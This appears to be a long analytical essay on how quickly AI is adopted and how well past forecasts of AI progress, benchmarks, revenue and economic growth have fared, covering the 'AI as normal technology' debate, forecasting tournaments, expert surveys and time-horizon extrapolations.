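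*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked one company for long enough to capture some adaptation. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covered 802 developers, some of whom joined or left during the period. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that the company later reversed did not increase.

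He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise in developers' output to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They are less sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing.

Ten months is far less than 40 years, so a keen company can make a large gain quickly. But most of this company's gain came in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, and by 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A bank or government department with decades-old software might see little benefit until it rebuilt its systems.

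The company also ran short of reviewers, and solved this mostly with more AI. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI program reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The steady rate of reversals is reassuring but limited evidence of quality, because people only reverse the mistakes they notice.

Open-source AI research projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of changes reviewed by people was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI authorship than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

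### How intensively people use AI

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which changes what people do. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low figure supports their view that people are slow to change their habits, but the rise shows that a better product can sometimes make that change unnecessary.

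The early surveys of working hours are now old, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, points out that surveys of adults miss AI that runs inside companies' own software. Spending measures use more directly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

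The median OpenAI researcher's AI use, at $2,400 a day, comes to about $50,000 a month, roughly 60 times the software company's figure. The comparison is loose, since the dates and jobs differ and OpenAI's figure uses list prices. Still, even an enthusiastic software company used far less AI per person than a frontier developer, and most other employers probably use less still.

### Waymo's slow expansion

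In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet the service still covers only some American cities.

Regulators can also stop a service after a single accident. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

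The Waymo example closely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about dangerous uses. It is a weaker guide to office work, because Waymo has to buy and maintain a car for every few passengers, while a software company can add a million users without making a physical product for them.

### The critics' replies

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to the essay, was written partly by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

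Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most such use is mundane or low-risk. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. The critics are right that general-purpose AI can enter a workplace without management deciding to adopt it, but that does not show that it changes how the workplace runs.

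Agents might also adapt companies to AI themselves. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable agent could learn a company's systems, write the missing software and ask colleagues about the rest, as a skilled new employee does. If so, uptake has been slow mainly because of what current models cannot do, and it could speed up quickly once they improve. In a small example from He and colleagues' study, automated reviewers relieved a bottleneck that AI had created.

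Narayanan compares this hope with the factory owners' belief that an electric engine could simply replace a steam engine. He and Kapoor point to barriers that even the most able employee cannot remove. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Their reply is convincing for regulated services but weaker for companies that are free to change their own procedures.

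The AI Futures Project attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to another limit of current models. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the project attributes the slowness to the amount of data AI needs, which may fall. The Cruise accident partly supports this explanation, since a human driver would know without practice that a car should stay still after hitting someone. But a car that learned faster would still need a regulator's permission.

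A further objection is that wide adoption may not matter. In *AI 2027*, the important users are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models. The AI Futures Project expects the superintelligence they build to help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption elsewhere.

Cyberattacks need even fewer users. One group with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations that have never adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say risks come from deployment, but a single attacker's use is enough to do harm, so slow diffusion offers no protection here. It may even make things worse if victims are slow to adopt AI for defence. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, the two sides agreed that spreading AI through the economy can help defenders.

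*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with electricity altogether, arguing that earlier inventions assisted human thought while AI can replace it. On this view, slow adoption results from how institutions work and is not evidence of how far AI will eventually change the world. Yet the critique grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to remain recognisable in 2035. Much of its disagreement is with the word "normal" rather than with their timetable.

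### How much Narayanan has conceded

The 2025 essay claimed that its argument held however fast AI methods improved. The guide repeated the claim for AI that improves itself, but admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in the joint statement, agreeing that their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team agreed in return that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

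In his keynote of 9 July 2026, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would transform the economy quickly. A company might say its model had improved itself when it had merely tested thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the creativity of all the world's AI researchers would be a far greater achievement. Even if AI did that, a new medicine would need clinical trials with thousands of patients, and laws that forbid some uses of AI would remain in force. Narayanan therefore still argues that many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory, though he no longer claims that they are certain to hold.

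This matters for the wider debate because the exception is the event his opponents predict. We cannot learn from the history of electricity whether AI will automate AI research, because power stations did not design better power stations. Someone who considers runaway self-improvement unlikely can still rely on the forecast of decades, but the framework offers little reassurance to anyone who expects such self-improvement by 2030.

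People can also disagree about what counts as a "discontinuity". The AI Futures Project says its forecast is a very steep but continuous curve. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled describes an acceleration, not a jump, so it does not meet Narayanan's condition. If research kept accelerating smoothly, the world could change as quickly as his critics expect, and the two sides might still not agree that his exception had applied.

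The lag itself is easier to observe. If software releases catch up with coding activity within two or three years, and old systems start to gain as much as new ones, adaptation will have taken years rather than decades in the profession that adopted AI first. That would be evidence against the timetable even without self-improvement. If the gap is still wide in 2030 despite much better models, it will be hard to attribute it to the models' limitations.

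## How well past forecasts of AI have done

The fifth premise is that forecasts, laws and safety tests fall behind AI. Forecasts are the easiest of the three to check, because researchers have recorded and graded them since 2016. Since about 2021, most forecasters have expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy, have often been the furthest off. But several well-known forecasts about society at large predicted much faster change than occurred.

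### Five tools and how researchers score them

| Tool | How it works | Usual way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Someone extends the line through past data | Gap between the line and the result |
| Expert survey | AI researchers estimate when AI will reach a milestone | Years between the median estimate and the event |
| Superforecaster panel | People with strong records give probabilities | Brier score or log score |
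| Prediction platform | Anyone can forecast, and the site gives more weight to people who have been right before | Brier score or log score |
| Written scenario | Authors describe what will happen and when | Real pace of events compared with the scenario's |

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5 per cent of the volunteers in forecasting tournaments, and warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions. In surveys, each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment.

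For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gave an event a 2 per cent chance, another gave it 10 per cent, and it happened, their Brier scores would be similar, at 0.96 and 0.81, but their log scores would be −3.9 and −2.3.

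Scenarios need to be measured differently, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If the world takes 12 months to reach a point that the scenario reached in eight, the world is moving at two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

Forecasters can be biased, meaning their errors lean in one direction, or overconfident, meaning their ranges are too narrow. Researchers can tell these faults apart by checking where the true answers fall within each person's forecasts. The table gives invented results for four people who each forecast 100 benchmark scores.

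| Forecaster | True score in the lowest 10% of the forecast | In the middle 80% | In the highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Biased towards slow progress | 2 | 68 | 30 |
| Overconfident | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Both | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The biased forecaster should raise every estimate. The overconfident one has no reason to raise or lower anything, but should give wider ranges.

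### Benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, which fell at the far upper end of their forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a prediction platform, was among the best calibrated. AI researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

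A larger test began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament lasted four months, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

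| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave the actual AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though they were surprised too. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. They did not underestimate technological progress in general. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, while the actual price was $7.50.

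The four AI results all depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias, since six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had picked the right year for the history essay, 2023.

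Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had arrived, and the researchers had given eight of those less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so soon. If their ranges had been sound, only about three of the 32 should have come that early. All nine also arrived before their median forecasts, but that comparison is unfair because every median was 2024 or later, so no median could yet have proved too early.

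Three of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, the researchers didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. They expected five more to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them within about three months of the survey.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with whatever number of years sounds reasonable. They would say a fairly hard task is five or ten years away whether they were asked in 2016 or 2022. The data partly support this, since the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between surveys. If he is right, the 2016 researchers' accuracy was largely luck.

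Forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about machines that could do every occupation, it was 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median date for human-level AI also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

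### Ranges that could not all be right

Overconfidence can be detected before anyone knows the answers. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the truth. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. An answer of "0 to 100" was certain to be right, but Carlini (2025) found that readers' ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right. If the readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten would be right.

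The other questions showed the same overconfidence. Some readers were 90 per cent sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini saw this overconfidence both in people who expected machines to take everyone's job and in those who thought language models would never be useful. His readers were not selected for forecasting skill, and nobody can tell from the test whether they were biased without knowing the real results.

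### Good forecasts of scores, poor forecasts of revenue

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, mostly its own followers. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
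|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as a yearly rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

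The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but many forecasters had help from news that came out while the survey was open. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 forecasters in the final ranking answered after the announcement.

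The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores because good hacking results would invite scrutiny.

The revenue forecasts were further off. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed two- or threefold growth. They also expected three times as much public concern as there was, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

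An older review, published on Open Philanthropy's website, also found that errors depend on the subject. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. The review found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters as a group underestimated how fast benchmark scores would improve, and overestimated how fast computing power and the number of AI papers would grow. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

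According to the review, some of these measures are probably not very informative about AI. One measured the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd's forecasts were also not very accurate, despite prize money. On a scale where spreading probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all numerical questions on Metaculus.

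### Mathematics and revenue in 2026

The errors grew again in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly Forecasting Research Institute survey in which Todd takes part.

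Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. AI Digest's followers were therefore closer than the panel, even though they answered more than six months earlier.

Errors in benchmark forecasts, measured in percentage points, are hard to compare with errors in dollars or dates, so the table converts some of the main errors into lengths of time.

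| Event | Who forecast it, and for when | When it happened | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | AI researchers in 2016: 2066 | By October 2026 | 40 years |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years |
| 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours | Public panel in spring 2026: end of 2026 | May 2026 | 7 months |
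| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year | Superforecasters: end of 2026 | By July 2026 | At least 5 months |

The theorem forecast came from the same survey that looked so accurate in 2023, so the survey looked less accurate once AI began to reach the harder milestones. Todd also did badly on mathematics, giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and making original discoveries. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

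Superforecasters also expected AI to take longer to match them at forecasting than it did. Their median date for AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 several models were statistically level with superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a team of AI programs by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance.

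Todd and most of the panel correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated its use at work, predicting that it would assist with 4 per cent of tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only olympiad gold in 2025 had come true. The four failures were:

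- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei said AI would write 90 per cent of code by late 2025.

Amodei made the prediction about code in March 2025, with a deadline of about six months. According to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, he said at the deadline that it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. That is a much narrower claim than the original. Company leaders' forecasts may be too early partly because they see what AI can do in their own offices and underestimate how long everyone else will take to adopt it. Todd's rule of thumb is that when the leader of an AI company says something will happen in six months, people should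 expect it in six to 18.

*AI 2027* is the best-documented example of a forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that events in 2025 moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5 per cent. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

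The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. If all 15 count equally, the pace rises to 75 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The group graded its own work, but it published its predictions and calculations. Its scenario has since become more accurate, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. By November 2026, the acceleration that METR attributed to AI had surprised even the group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put that acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

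### Whether the grading exaggerates the errors

The organisers of the 2022 tournament and the AI Impacts surveys wrote their questions years before the results, so they could not have chosen them with hindsight. Selection is a bigger concern with Todd's article and AI Forecast Ledger. Todd wrote after a year of spectacular results in mathematics and naturally featured them prominently, while the Ledger collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be bold. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

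Grading forecasts of when an event will happen too early favors finding ones that were too slow, because an event that comes sooner than predicted reveals the error immediately, while a forecast can't be judged too fast until the predicted date has passed. This affects the questions about olympiad gold and a famous mathematics problem. It doesn't affect questions with a fixed deadline, such as most of those in AI Digest's survey, where benchmark forecasts erred in both directions but revenue was still almost double the forecast.

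The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the errors too. Forecasters usually ask about tests that the industry is watching, and developers work hardest on those. Epoch AI notes that some companies employ people to raise their scores on SWE-bench. When forecasters underestimate a score, the reason may be that developers targeted the test, rather than that AI became more capable in general. Targeting can't explain the results on the open mathematics problems, whose answers no developer could have put into the training data, or the money that customers paid.

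### Extrapolation against expert judgment

Earlier evidence gave reason to expect simple extrapolation to do well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study in which political experts made worse predictions than crude statistical rules, and notes that progress in computer chips, genome sequencing and solar power had been very regular. The 2022 tournament compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the trend rule.

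That result covers all 38 questions, including many about rare disasters that did not happen and quantities that barely change, where both rules are hard to beat. There is less evidence about AI alone, but it supports the same conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024. Assuming it would triple again in 2025 gives about $20 billion, which was a third too low but closer than the $16 billion that AI Digest's respondents expected.

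In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, which was METR's original rate. With the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in January, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

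Forecasters who extrapolate still have to choose which trend to extend. Todd says his early forecasts underestimated progress because he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his estimate halfway between the old trend and the new. That was reasonable when either trend was possible, and it was wrong only because the faster one continued. He also misread percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so the same rate of progress would take a score of 10 per cent to 20, not 12.

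For quantities with a measured history, extending the recent trend has done at least as well as most experts over a year or two, with moderate errors. This method does not help predict events with no precedent. AI solved no Millennium Prize problems until 2026, so extending the trend would have predicted none that year either. Expert surveys did no better on such events, and their predicted dates were off by decades. Superforecasters' timing errors on AI were smaller but persistent, and their general forecasting skill did not make up for following the field less closely than the people who build the models.

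## Why informed forecasters still disagree

In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* reported on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which about 80 per cent of each group thought the world would be much the same at the end of 2030 as in 2026. Within a month, Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take control from people within six to 12 months.

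Forecasters disagree partly because they are talking about different events. But much of the disagreement remains when they answer the same question, and even when they have incentives to understand each other.

### What each forecast predicts

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, notes that people use "timelines" for at least six different things, from the date when a system with particular abilities exists to the date when humans can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project separates three milestones:

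- **Automated Coder:** an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI that can take over AI research.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI that could automate all white-collar work.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. The group moved them much earlier in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent, while the group thinks it is more likely than not. He thinks many people should have revised their views months earlier,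 and worries that some now expect superintelligence in 2027.

Christiano warns of the risk of a later and worse event, AI takeover, but does not forecast that it will happen. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security have improved.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 69 prominent economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. The AI specialists included employees of AI companies, so the disagreement is not simply between economists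 and people who build AI. Economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business expect continued growth. Their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

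Several of these forecasts could come true together. An AI company could automate its research in 2028 while most streets, shops and wages still looked familiar in 2030. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like" conditions, a figure EconoTimes used in its headline. Even that is less extreme than it sounds, because reaching it from about $31 trillion in late 2025 would require growth of 7 to 8 per cent a year, including inflation.

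### Fourteen growth forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth. The table shows seven of them.

| Estimate | Effect on yearly growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | +0.07 points | American TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | +0.15 points | American productivity and GDP to 2035 |
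| IMF, 2025 | +0.2 points | European productivity over five years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | +1.5 points | American labour productivity in the ten years after widespread adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | +2.8 points | Output if AI makes mental work 30% more productive and also speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Growth of 18% | Output if AI can do every task within 20 years |
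| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | Growth of 30% | World output by 2035, after enormous investment in computing |

Several of the 14 forecasts share methods or inputs, so they are not independent. The IMF and European Central Bank estimates use Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton shares his assumption that AI is profitable in only 23 per cent of the tasks it could help with. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity boost from the Goldman Sachs and Baily estimates. If the 23 per cent figure is too low, several of the low forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

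The highest figures are model results that depend on stated assumptions, and the researchers who produced them don't necessarily expect them to come true. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally predict average American growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years. Anton Korinek contributed to both the 2.8-point and the 18 per cent estimates, but he need not have changed his view of economics between them, because the 18 per cent estimate assumes an AI that can do everything.

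Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults about AI, and the median answers matched their "substantial" scenario, in which GDP is about 8 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Growth in that scenario reaches 5.4 per cent, more than double what the public predicted in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The samples differ, but people may also expect a great deal from AI without reflecting that in their GDP forecasts.

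### Two attempts to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar. The institute asked both groups how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave a probability of 5 per cent, and the median AI expert gave 25 per cent.

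Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how the organisers tried to bring the superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement. They showed each group the other's arguments and rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning. They also rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, which required understanding its best case. By the end, the superforecasters had fallen to 2.5 per cent while the AI experts were still at 25 per cent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

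Forecasters with dozens of questions to answer may have spent too little time on AI, so the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about it for a second exercise, an "adversarial collaboration". They spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months, and had to summarise their opponents' main arguments to those opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The group was small, but misunderstanding is a poor explanation for a disagreement that persisted after this much work.

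Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak and the starting beliefs strong. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, which gives neither side much reason to move. Bayes' rule shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The table applies the rule to the two groups' final probabilities.

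| Likelihood ratio | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% | 29% |
| 3 | 7% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 77% |
| 39 | 50% | 93% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still make very different forecasts. Summarising an argument well doesn't make it stronger evidence. Asterisk admits that this explanation is partly circular if a "weak" argument just means one that failed to persuade. The explanation also fits the AI experts better than the superforecasters, who halved their probability of explosive growth, as if they had taken the arguments as evidence against it.

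### Which history AI belongs to

People's starting probabilities depend on what they compare AI with. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The same event belongs to many categories, and each has a different track record.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude way to see the size of the effect. It estimates the chance of an outcome as

(times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2).

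If AI is one more general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, its record of precedents is poor. If there have been ten such technologies and none pushed world growth above 15 per cent, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 1 ÷ 12, or 8 per cent, chance of doing so. If AI instead substitutes for researchers, ideas no longer depend on the number of people. The closest precedents are then arguably farming and industrialisation, which let populations grow and produce more ideas. By Hanson's estimates, each made growth at least 60 times faster. With two successes in two cases, the same rule gives 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent.

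Someone unsure which category is right can take a weighted average. A 25 per cent chance that AI belongs in the second category gives an overall probability of 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance gives 42 per cent. This is why METR's findings at Anthropic matter so much to people who expect explosive growth. METR measured nothing about the economy, but its findings bear on whether AI can replace researchers at all.

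Both categories are biased. Using the first means assuming that AI will remain a tool, which is the point in dispute. The second includes farming and industrialisation because growth sped up after them. Since 1950, the number of researchers in rich countries has multiplied without making their economies grow faster. Adding that one failure to the second category lowers the estimate from 75 to 60 per cent.

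Williams starts from the broadest category, extraordinary predictions, which rarely come true. He considers this a good but not decisive reason for doubt. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction.

### From two working days to a working month

Extrapolated forecasts depend on which estimate of the trend is used, even though extrapolation seems to avoid the reference-class problem by needing only a trend. Going from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours (two working days) to one of 167 hours (a working month) takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take about 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, but about 12 months at its latest estimate of 3.6 months.

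If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time should itself shrink. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months.

| Doubling time | Months to a working month | To a working year (2,000 hours) | To a 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 months | 24 | 49 | 86 |
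| Always 3.6 months | 12 | 25 | 44 |
| 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 11 | 19 | 26 |
| 3.6 months, then 20% shorter each time | 9.5 | 14 | 17 |

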